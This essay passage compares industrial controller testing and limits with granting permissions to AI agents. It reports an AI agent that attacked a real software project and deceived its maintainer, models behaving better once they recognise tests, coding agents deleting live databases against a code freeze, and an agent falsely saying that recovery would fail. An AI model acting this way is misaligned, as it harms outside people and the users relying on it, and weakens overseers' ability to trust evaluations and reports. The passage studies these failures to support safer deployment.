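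Once a company is ready to allow small real actions, it could borrow the design of the cooling trial, assigning refund cases at random to the agent or an employee and comparing the results. Two hours were enough to separate the effects of the controllers in a building, but a shop may take weeks to reply, and a rude request in one case may spoil the next case with the same shop. The company would have to wait longer before counting results, and perhaps assign all of a shop's cases to either the agent or an employee.

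### When an agent can tell that it is a trial

A PID controller's output depends on its measurements, its constants and the error it has added up so far. It would be computed in the same way if somebody cut the wire to the valve. The disconnection can still distort the output, through the integral term. Suppose the setpoint is 95 °C and the operator is content to hold the column at 94.8 °C. The error of 0.2 °C never goes away, so after an hour the integral has reached

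0.2 °C × 3,600 s = 720 °C·s

If K₂ is 0.01 percentage points of valve opening per °C·s, the controller is now asking for 7.2 points more steam than it would have at the start. If it were connected, the extra steam would have removed the error long before. Engineers expect this drift and can calculate it. They correct it by continually resetting the integral so that the controller's output agrees with the actual valve position:

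∫e dt = (u_actual − K₁·e − K₃·de/dt) / K₂

No such correction exists for an agent that behaves differently because it has worked out that it is in a trial. A language model can infer this from the text it reads, for example from an invented company with no history or a task that seems designed to tempt it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of the safety lab Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

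A trial will overstate the danger if the agent decides that the people and systems around it aren't real and so does things that it would not do to real ones. It will understate the danger if the agent decides that somebody is testing its conduct and so behaves better than it would in normal use. Either conclusion can also be wrong.

### The July 2026 incident and its replays

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs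 using Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to compromise a real software project and deceive its maintainer, whom it described in its reasoning as a simulated part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The institute wanted to know whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had had better evidence that its target was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. In long tasks, an agent periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The team took a summary from just before the attack and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to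 the test and that the internet was real. In some runs, the agent continued the task while another model made up the results of its tool calls. In others, the team simply asked the agent about the target.

This is similar to the cooling team's sensitivity tests. Both changed one part of the input, kept the rest the same and looked for a change that should follow. Mythos 5 did not make that change. It continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 pieces of information, even though after about four pieces it would more often than not say, when the team asked, that the attack was harmful and outside the test's scope. When the team also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

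Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, they said that doing so would harm a real person. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the wording of the question. When they were asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models clearly attacked someone they had said was real. Even so, a trial that only asks an agent what it thinks of an action can miss this problem, as it would have with Mythos 5, which would have given mostly the right answers and then done the wrong thing.

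Its reasons were often poor. For example, it sometimes argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, even though Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks encourages it, but they didn't have the information about training needed to check.

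They also tested eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios to see how often each would carry out an attack on an outsider. OpenAI made the GPT models, and Anthropic made the others.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the attack | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
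| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were made up. The team left it out of the main analysis of the replays for the same reason. It might behave better with real results, but the attacks went beyond its instructions even in a simulation. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of its runs reached the model's context limit before the scenario ended.

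The low figures for the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret because those models suspected a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. The drop from 60% to almost nothing could reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate the two. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

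A simple calculation shows how much this matters for a decision to widen an agent's permissions. Suppose the agent recognises a share a of its trial runs as tests and always behaves well in those. If its true rate of misconduct is v, the trial will show only

v_trial = (1 − a)·v, so v = v_trial / (1 − a)

If 1% of trial runs show misconduct and the agent recognises 80% of runs as trials (a = 80%), the true rate is 5%. If it recognises 98%, the true rate is 50%. If it recognises every trial, the formula divides by zero, as the importance weight did, because no trial run resembles normal use.

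The company also can't reliably measure *a*. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2% of its runs, but when the team asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted that answer, or the model may have had reasons to suspect a test that it never wrote down.

Bad behaviour in a trial without authority can give a company good reason to withhold permissions from an agent. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. That seems right, given that Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation during the July incident and was wrong. A clean result is weaker support for granting permissions, and a large number of clean runs doesn't make up for the agent having recognised them as tests.

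### Trials built from real traffic

A trial is harder to recognise when it is built from real use. In a method it calls Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes past conversations, has a new model write the next response in place of the old one, and checks the new responses for undesired behaviour. Its studies of the GPT-5 series tracked 20 categories of such behaviour, including lying about tools. The studies used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow this use of their data, and software first removed identifying information.

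The method predicts quite well how a release will change a model's behaviour. In a study of GPT-5.4, for categories of bad behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. The conversations also gave the models far fewer signs that they were being tested than conventional evaluations do.

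An agent may suspect that it is in a simulation even when its inputs are real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models showed awareness of a simulation in the company's internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. The share is small, but unlike a plant controller, an agent can mistake real work for a simulation and may then take risks with real people, as Mythos 5 did.

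Deployment Simulation has the new model continue from a point in a logged interaction, like the shadow trial that gives the refund agent an employee's first few steps. This is often enough for a chatbot, because a harmful answer does harm as soon as someone reads it. But an agent needs the result of each tool call before it can continue, and if its call differs from the logged one, somebody has to simulate the result.

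Real traffic also comes from agents with the permissions they had at the time. If an agent has only read email and written drafts, its logs contain thousands of real inboxes but no replies to anything it sent. The company can use those logs to test how the next version would read and draft, but not to find out what will happen when it can send email, which the company needs to know to decide whether to give it that permission.

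## How much authority does a clean record justify?

Once an agent starts to act, its log contains the results of its actions. Suppose a purchasing department lets its agent send 50 small refund requests, and none goes wrong. Before widening the agent's permissions, the department should work out how often the agent could fail and still produce that record.

### The arithmetic of no failures

Suppose each request fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

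(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 50, the bound is 5.8%, so an agent that fails about one time in 17 could still have a perfect score over AWS's 50-action window.

| Clean actions | Highest failure rate they allow | Time needed at one decision every five minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% | 50 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 4 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.5 days |
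| 30,000 | 0.01% | 104 days |

The bound isn't a forecast. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), by the pair who proposed the Digital Apprentice, points out that someone who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would, after ten clean actions, put the chance that the next one fails at 1 in 12. The paper objects to promoting an agent after ten approvals because ten can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

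A failure doesn't have to end the test, but it makes the test longer. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that a tester needs 45 runs with no failures to show with 90% confidence that a controller fails at most 5% of the time. The total rises to 77 runs if there is one failure, 105 if there are two and 132 if there are three.

Taneja and Weber use a stricter rule, under which any rejection resets the count to zero. For a 5% limit, an agent needs 59 clean approvals in a row. They calculate that this takes 392 approvals on average, which is the figure for an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time. By the same formula, an agent that fails 1% of the time needs about 81, and one that fails 10% of the time needs about 5,000. So an agent with twice the permitted failure rate will still pass eventually if it can keep trying. The 95% confidence applies to a single run of a length fixed in advance, not to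 the best run in a long series. Counting every action, including failures, avoids this problem.

Taneja and Weber note that an agent's record shows only how often it fails while someone is checking its work, and that promotion removes the checking.

### When the trials are not independent

A controller that decides every five minutes makes 30,000 decisions in about 104 days. If all of them are sound, that is weaker evidence of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 than 30,000 independent decisions would be, because the column's state barely changes in five minutes. If a faulty sensor leads the controller to a bad decision, it will probably make another one five minutes later.

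Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n clean decisions is then

(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ e^(−n(1 − λ)p)

when p is small. In effect, n decisions count as only n(1 − λ) independent ones, and a run of failures lasts 1/(1 − λ) decisions on average. For the 30,000 decisions, this gives:

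| Average length of a run of bad decisions | λ | Equivalent independent decisions | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One decision | about 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 50 minutes | 0.9 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 8 hours | 0.99 | 300 | 1% |
| 3.5 days | 0.999 | 30 | 9% |

If bad decisions come in runs of about eight hours, showing that their rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 28 years. A clean record also gives almost no information about λ, because it contains no failures to show whether they cluster. Engineers have to estimate λ from how long a fault or unusual condition normally lasts.

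Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence that an assessor's prior beliefs allow. If those beliefs include some doubt that the tests are independent, more clean tests first raise this confidence and then lower it. A reliable system would produce a very long clean record, but so would tests that were all too easy or a checker that missed failures. In some cases, a few isolated failures would leave the assessor more confident than none, because they show that the tests can detect a failure.

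### Why the sum is harder for agents

The formula assumes one failure rate, but an agent does many kinds of work. If only two of its last 50 actions were refund requests and both went well, the record still allows a failure rate of up to 78% on refunds.

The mix of work can also change without any change in the agent. Suppose the agent mishandles 0.1% of plain requests and 20% of disputed ones. If 5% of its cases are disputed, its overall failure rate is

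0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 1.1%

If the share of disputed cases rises to 30%, the rate becomes 6.1%. Promotion alone can cause such a shift, because a department that trusts its agent more will probably give it harder cases.

The actions that could do the most harm are often rare. If an agent makes one payment in every 1,000 actions, a clean record of 30,000 actions contains only 30 payments, which is consistent with a payment failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. A plant has rare events too, such as a cooling failure on a hot day, but engineers can list many of them and have separate shutdown equipment for the worst.

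Other people may also try to mislead an agent. Someone who wants to steal from the department will try different wordings until one works and then use that email repeatedly. A random sample of emails shows how often the agent mishandles ordinary ones, but that rate puts no limit on how often the thief's email succeeds.

Repeated attempts also matter for tasks with many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers evaluations that divide a dangerous task into stages and run the agent a few times from the start of each stage. If every run fails, the evaluators have evidence about single attempts from prepared starting points. Once deployed, an agent may try many times and keep its progress, so a failed attempt sets it back only a little.

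Agents can be tested much faster than a distillation column, because a company can run 300 copies on 100 different tasks each and collect 30,000 results in a day. The copies can be identical when the company is estimating the failure rate, since it wants to measure the faults they share. But the tasks must differ, and a day of testing can't include a change that happens next month.

The shared faults matter more after deployment. A stuck valve affects one column, while an email that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool the others on the same day. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of an agent work on the same task, with the second continuing in the first one's workspace. Cases where both copies broke the rules were four times as common as they would be if the failures were independent. Some of this excess probably came from the shared task and workspace,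 but a second copy is still a poor safeguard against the first one's mistakes.

### DEPLOY-RL: a gate that can decline to decide

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a statistical test for whether a learned controller may run an industrial process. The test begins with a deployment contract, which fixes four things:

- The operating conditions the controller must handle, and how common each one is. In the experiments, 70% were normal and 30% were stressful, with problems such as sensor noise and delays.
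- The highest acceptable failure probability, ε, set at 5%.
- The acceptable chance of approving an unsafe controller, α, set at 10%.
- The fallback controller, which runs the process if the learned one isn't approved.

Each simulated run gets a score of

1 − (0.5·v + 0.3·c + 0.2·t)

where v is the rate of limit violations, c measures how bad the worst outcomes are, and t is the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

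The software searches for the conditions under which the controller starts to fail. It runs most of its simulations near those conditions, particularly those that are common under the contract. A neural network then turns the results into a risk estimate, r, between 0 and 1.

Since r may be too low, the team checked the network on 500 other controllers whose failure rates they had measured separately. A safe controller counts as an error of 0, and an unsafe one as an error of 1 − r. The team sorted the 500 errors and took the 451st smallest as a safety margin, q, so about 90% of the errors are no larger than q. The rule is:

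- Deploy if r + q ≤ 0.05.
- Refuse if r > 0.05.
- Otherwise abstain, and leave the fallback in charge.

With a margin of 0.02, for example, the gate would deploy a controller with r = 0.02, abstain at 0.04 and refuse at 0.08.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Of the controllers it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of 14 other methods. It decided to deploy or refuse in 88.6% of cases and abstained in the rest. Without the option to abstain, the unsafe share of approved controllers rose to 16.4%.

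The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. Under it, at most 10% of all candidates will be both unsafe and approved. If a gate approved only one candidate in five, half of those approved could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. Robust predictive control, the type of controller used as the fallback, itself had an unsafe rate of 11.2% in the same comparison.

The guarantee also holds only when conditions match the contract. Unsafe approvals rose to 7.2% when actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Repeated recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. These results all come from simulation, and Jang and colleagues recommend adding shadow mode and simulator checks before real use.

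The contract would be the first thing to fail for an agent. The paper machine's stress conditions were described by just three numbers, for noise, delay and drift. The search method works for about five to ten numbers, which aren't enough to describe everything that might arrive in an agent's inbox. An attacker would also deliberately create conditions the contract doesn't cover.

The guarantee also assumes that the new controller is like a random draw from the same pool as the earlier ones. Jang and colleagues approximated this by training about 500 controllers with different settings and random starting points. No company has 500 comparable agents with measured failure rates, and a new model may differ from all the earlier ones. The test cases must also be fresh, but a language model may have read similar cases in training or may recognise that it is being tested. Abstaining doesn't depend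 on any of these assumptions, and a company could already do it by leaving an agent's permissions unchanged when the evidence is unclear.

### When a record stops counting

A record is evidence about the system that produced it. For a service built on a language model, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts the model's weights, system prompt, retrieval, filters and routing among the parts of that system. It separates changes to these parts from changes in how people use the service and in how assessors judge the answers, because each kind of change can invalidate a different part of the evidence.

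The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find this rule understandable but wasteful. If engineers remove a known fault and change nothing else, or add an independent safety monitor, the new version is probably no worse than the old one. The old record should then still count as evidence, discounted for the chance that the change made the system worse.

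That argument is weaker for a new language model, which replaces the old one entirely. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well successive versions of six model families judged search results, and newer versions misjudged cases that older ones had judged correctly. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged episodes, it reproduced none of them, while the original model reproduced all of them. The new model may still have done the tasks well in a different way.

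A model can also change without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in all eight runs of an experiment in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June, all with the same dated version of GPT-4o. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. A change in how the provider ran the model might also explain the difference, but in either case the May record stopped applying within weeks.

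Shajari goes further and doesn't presume that an agent keeps its authority after a relevant change in its memory or learned skills. This is a problem for agents that learn from their work, because the experience that builds their record also changes them.

After replacing a valve, a plant engineer can repeat the small test moves from commissioning and compare the column's response with the process model. The retest can be narrow because the engineer knows which loops use the valve. A new sentence in an agent's prompt may affect any of its tasks, so retesting the agent has to be broad. Plants don't always describe their retests clearly, as with the revised controller at ENEOS.

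Several papers propose retesting systems built on language models when they change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompts or the main documents change. For agents in industrial plants, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed, logging it with every decision, and replaying recorded faults at each update. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model version changes, until it passes validation again.

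Unlike the trust decay in Sato's draft, these release gates respond to a new model even if the agent works every day. But they can't respond to a change nobody has noticed. AWS partly addresses this problem by mixing test cases with known correct behaviour into live traffic.

Passing a fixed set of tests also proves less than the number of tests suggests. If 200 cases were a random sample of the agent's work, passing all of them would bound the failure rate at 1.5%. But a test set normally consists of past failures and important cases, and developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes, so a pass mainly shows that known faults haven't returned.

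A reasonable policy after a change is to narrow the agent's permissions and require a shorter new record before restoring them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) illustrates how much the old record can add, using a self-driving vehicle that moves to conditions that are probably somewhat easier and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. With no earlier record, an assessor could be at least 84.4% confident that the vehicle meets its target. A record of 1,000 earlier scenarios without failure raises this to 89.9%, and a longer one adds almost nothing more.

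### Harder tests

A company can get more evidence from each test by choosing harder cases. Salako, Strigini and Zhao explain why this can be valid. The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each type of case, weighted by how often each type occurs. A test with a larger share of failure-prone types therefore has a higher failure rate than ordinary work, so an upper bound on the test's failure rate also holds for ordinary work.

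An agent that fails on 0.1% of plain requests and 20% of disputed ones has a 58% chance of a clean record over 50 ordinary cases, 5% of them disputed. If half of the cases are disputed, the chance falls to about 0.5%. This method of testing more hard cases fails if the cases are unrealistic or the company is wrong about which types are hard, and it doesn't cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

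When a change affects only some cases, the company can test just those. Zhao and colleagues had a log of 7,200 episodes and wanted to evaluate two new gates that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. The log contained no refusals, so the team reran the affected episodes, each from a copy of the sandbox saved just before the gate would have refused a command. They estimated that the agent would do harm in 27.9% of episodes with the first gate and 15.8% with the second. Live tests gave 28.8% and 16.5%. With a limit of 25%, the first gate failed and the second passed under both methods, and the reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach the same decision.

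### Stricter limits for costlier mistakes

The department can also set a limit for each kind of action according to what a mistake would cost. Suppose it accepts an average loss of $1 per action:

| Cost of one mistake | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean actions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | 5% | 59 |
| $500 | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

Few agents will make 29,956 payments of the third kind, so in practice a person would keep approving those payments. Taneja and Weber get a similar result with a simpler rule. Their software sorts actions into 33 classes and always requires approval for 13 of them, including deleting data and changing access rights, however good the agent's record is.

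Weighting failures by severity requires a log that records what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a vehicle's safety monitor, which can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real hazard. It shows that if the log counts both simply as failures, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the log cautiously.

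### Smaller grants

A company doesn't have to show that an agent is safe forever. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how much further a system may run before the chance of an accident becomes too high. Their answer depends on the prior probability P that the system has no relevant fault at all. After n clean actions, the chance that the next m are also clean is at least the smallest value of

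[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

over every failure rate q that a faulty system might have. If the department wants a 95% chance of no failures, 1,000 clean requests justify the following:

| Prior probability of no relevant fault | Further requests |
| --- | --- |
| 7% | 40 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |

The first row is probably the most realistic for an agent with a browser and an inbox. Bishop and colleagues don't expect much prior confidence of this kind even for self-driving cars on public roads, where they suggest that strong evidence of a very low failure rate can substitute for it during a short early period.

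At 7%, each grant extends the record by 4%, so doubling the record would take 18 grants, each with up to a 5% chance of a failure. Because grants are measured in requests rather than days, if the department keeps adding copies of the agent, it will use up each grant sooner and have less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

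## Can an agent's actions be kept small?

Granting an agent 40 more requests limits how many actions it can take before someone reviews its record again, but a single one of them could still be disastrous. Process plants also limit the size of each action. This takes only a few numbers per valve, but it depends on properties of valves that most of an agent's tools lack.

### Ranges and move limits

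Engineers give a controller a fixed list of outputs, with a range and a move limit for each. For a steam valve whose position at minute t is u(t), the limits might be

40% ≤ u(t) ≤ 50% and |u(t) − u(t−1)| ≤ d

with d set to one percentage point. Suppose the valve is at 45% when a sensor fails and the controller starts to open it. An alarm sounds three minutes later. By then the valve has moved at most three points, to 48%. Without the move limit, it could have gone to 50% at once. Without the range, it would be fully open after 55 minutes if nobody responded to the alarm.

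So in the T minutes before anyone notices a fault, the controller can move the valve by at most d × T, or to the edge of its range if that is nearer.

Every predictive control product that Qin and Badgwell surveyed lets engineers set hard maximum, minimum and rate-of-change limits for each output. These limits prevent violent moves and keep the lower-level control loops in a range where they can still work.

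They also slow down correct responses. If a colder feed means the column needs eight more points of steam, this controller takes eight minutes to supply them. Engineers face the same trade-off with a gentler method, which adds a penalty for movement to the controller's calculation. Gous (2011), in *A systematic approach to the tuning of multivariable Dynamic Matrix Control (DMC)*, explains that a higher penalty makes the valve move less but leaves more error in the temperature or level. Eight engineers tuned the same controller for a distillation plant, and their penalties for one output ranged from 0.02 to 100 because they had no shared definition of a good response. Gous still thinks it is far better to make a controller too sluggish than to make the plant oscillate.

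Tight limits can also make a bad controller look good. In an interview with McMillan and Weiner in *Model Predictive Control*, the control specialist Mark Darby warns that overly narrow limits reduce a controller's benefits or hide its problems. He wants engineers to track how much time each output spends at its limit. A similar measure would be useful for an agent, because if a $50 cap blocks a third of its purchases, its clean record is partly due to the cap.

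### Limits on outcomes need a prediction

Software can guarantee a limit on an action by checking the action before sending it. But enforcing a limit on an outcome, such as keeping the tray below 97 °C, depends on predicting the action's effect, as in the cooling trial by Luo and colleagues.

Suppose the tray is at 96 °C and the model predicts a rise of 0.3 °C for each point of valve opening. Opening the valve three points would bring the tray to 96.9 °C, just under the temperature limit of 97 °C. If the true rise is 0.4 °C per point, the tray reaches 97.2 °C and exceeds that limit. The move limit holds even if the model is wrong, but it restricts only how far the controller moves the valve. A change in the feed could push the tray past 97 °C while the valve stays still.

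For this reason, most of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey treat outcome limits as soft. The limit becomes

y ≤ 97 + s, with s ≥ 0

where y is the predicted temperature and s is the size of the violation, and the controller pays a penalty that grows with s. With a hard limit, a large disturbance could leave the controller with no permitted move at all.

People can also set limits on both an agent's actions and their outcomes. Software can check a limit on actions, such as "send at most 20 emails a day", by counting the emails. A limit on outcomes, such as "don't annoy our suppliers", is harder to check because nobody has a model of supplier annoyance comparable to the model of a column. Most of what a purchasing department cares about is probably outcomes like this.

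### A heating network with 81 choices

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller with unusually tight limits on its actions. The controller ran the heating network of a research factory, which has two units that generate both heat and electricity, a gas boiler and a heat store. Every three minutes, it chose one of three settings for each of these four devices, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible actions. The boiler and the heat-and-power units could be off or run at one of two fixed setpoints, and the store could charge, discharge or do nothing.

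A mask, which removes forbidden choices before the controller picks one, kept each heat-and-power unit running for at least three hours once it had started. This protects the unit from wear but prevents the controller from quickly correcting a mistaken start. If the water temperature left its permitted range, the old rule-based controller took over until the temperature recovered.

| Measure | Simulation, old rules | Simulation, learned | Real system, old rules | Real system, learned |
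| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The simulation covered 90 days and the real comparison only three, from different starting conditions. The learned controller ran stably in both, but on the real system it cost slightly more than the old rules and kept the water at its target less reliably.

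The limits can't explain most of this disappointing result, because the same limits applied in the simulation, where the controller cut costs by 18%. Lademann and colleagues say the fixed settings reduce what the controller could achieve, but they didn't train a version without those settings, so nobody knows by how much. They mainly blame differences between the simulation and the real system, along with missing forecasts and the way the controller weighed future costs.

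The controller also behaved in unfamiliar ways despite the limits. It left one heat-and-power unit off the whole time and kept switching the store between charging and discharging, which Lademann and colleagues think operators might find hard to accept.

### One command, one database

Move limits protect a column because of three properties that an agent's commands lack: a valve position is a number, a small change in it usually has a small effect, and the column takes minutes to respond.

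Take the database command "DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7", which deletes one order. Without "WHERE id = 7", it deletes all of them. An engineer can measure how far the temperature moves per point of valve opening and write

|Δy| ≤ K·|Δu|

where Δu is the change in the valve, Δy is the resulting change in temperature, and K comes from test moves on the column. No value of K works for commands, because there is no measure of distance between two commands that says much about the distance between their effects.

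Plants have exceptions too. A sticking valve stays still through several small signals and then jumps, and a boiler is either on or off. But engineers can list these exceptions and deal with each one, by repairing the valve or setting a minimum runtime for the boiler.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company whose software lets people build apps by describing them. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the old version wouldn't work, but it did, and he recovered the data.

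The freeze was a strict limit on actions, since it permitted no changes. But it evidently existed only as an instruction, and the agent could still reach the live database. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation of the development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is much closer to what a plant does, because it removes an output from the controller's list instead of relying on an instruction not to use it.

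A similar deletion in April 2026 took nine seconds, which would have left little time for an alarm. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent ran into a problem with login details during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the company's live data. At that speed, an agent could make 20 deletions before an alarm at three minutes. Limiting the agent to one call a minute wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because a single call deleted the data.

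When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the mistake it describes is easy to make, because the command identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which doesn't show whether the data matters.

### Narrower tools and lists of allowed actions

Nobody had given the PocketOS agent a tool for deleting volumes, but it could run commands, and it found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file on the user's machine. According to The Daily WTF, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also allowed volumes to be deleted.

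In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the incident from the point of view of Railway, which hosted the data. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but its process for issuing them made it easy to end up with one for the whole account. Its dashboard already delayed every deletion by 48 hours, but the agent used an older interface that deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

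That delay replaces one of the missing properties, a slow response that leaves time for an alarm. A column has this property because of its physics, whereas Railway chose to add it to deletions. The method suits deletions because they are rarely urgent, but a purchasing department would have little use for an agent that held every email for 48 hours.

Railway also directs agents to a connection with a fixed set of tools, for projects that the user selects. Abdelwahab overstates the protection this gives when he concludes that an agent using it can't go rogue. The fixed set rules out actions that aren't in it, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, and an agent that also has a shell and a stray token can bypass the set altogether, unless controls outside the agent stop it.

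Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, separates agents that can only read from those that can also make changes, and treats code execution and network access as further increases in exposure. On that view, a company that wants to keep actions small should first remove the agent's shell access.

Many companies will want to keep the shell and list the commands an agent may use in it. A list of allowed commands is safer than a list of banned ones, since nobody can think of every command to ban. But the allowed commands have to be narrow. If the list includes Python, the agent can write a program that does what the other entries forbid. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that even a database query that begins with SELECT, which normally only reads data, may call a function that changes something. Tomašev and colleagues suggest setting permissions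 for single operations, such as reading certain rows of a table or running one particular function. A company that does this has more or less replaced the shell with a set of small tools.

### Caps on spending

Purchases seem to be the part of an agent's work most like adjusting a valve, because their size is a number. A cap of $50 per purchase corresponds to the move limit. On its own, the cap still lets many small purchases add up to a large sum, just as a move limit without a range lets a valve move far from its starting position in small steps.

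| Limits on the agent | Most it can spend |
| --- | --- |
| $50 per purchase | No maximum: 1,000 purchases come to $50,000 |
| $50 per purchase, 10 purchases a day | $500 a day, or $182,500 a year |
| The same, and $2,000 in total until a person reviews the account | $2,000 |

An allowed range limits a valve's position no matter how many times it moves, and the valve is easy to move back. An agent's spending accumulates with each purchase, so the agent needs a limit on its running total, and that total should reset only after someone has checked the purchases. If a $500 limit resets automatically at midnight, the agent can spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after.

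The loss before anyone notices follows the same rule as the valve:

largest loss = cap per purchase × purchases per hour × hours until someone checks

An agent that can make six purchases an hour, each capped at $50, can lose up to $7,200 (50 × 6 × 24) between daily checks. The department can reduce this by lowering the cap, allowing fewer purchases an hour or checking more often. Checking twice a day halves the possible loss without restricting the agent.

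The total has to cover every copy of the agent. Twenty copies with $2,000 each can spend $40,000, and if they share a fault, they may well spend it in the same week. The total also has to include what the company has committed to pay. A $50 monthly subscription costs $600 a year, even though the first payment looks like a $50 purchase.

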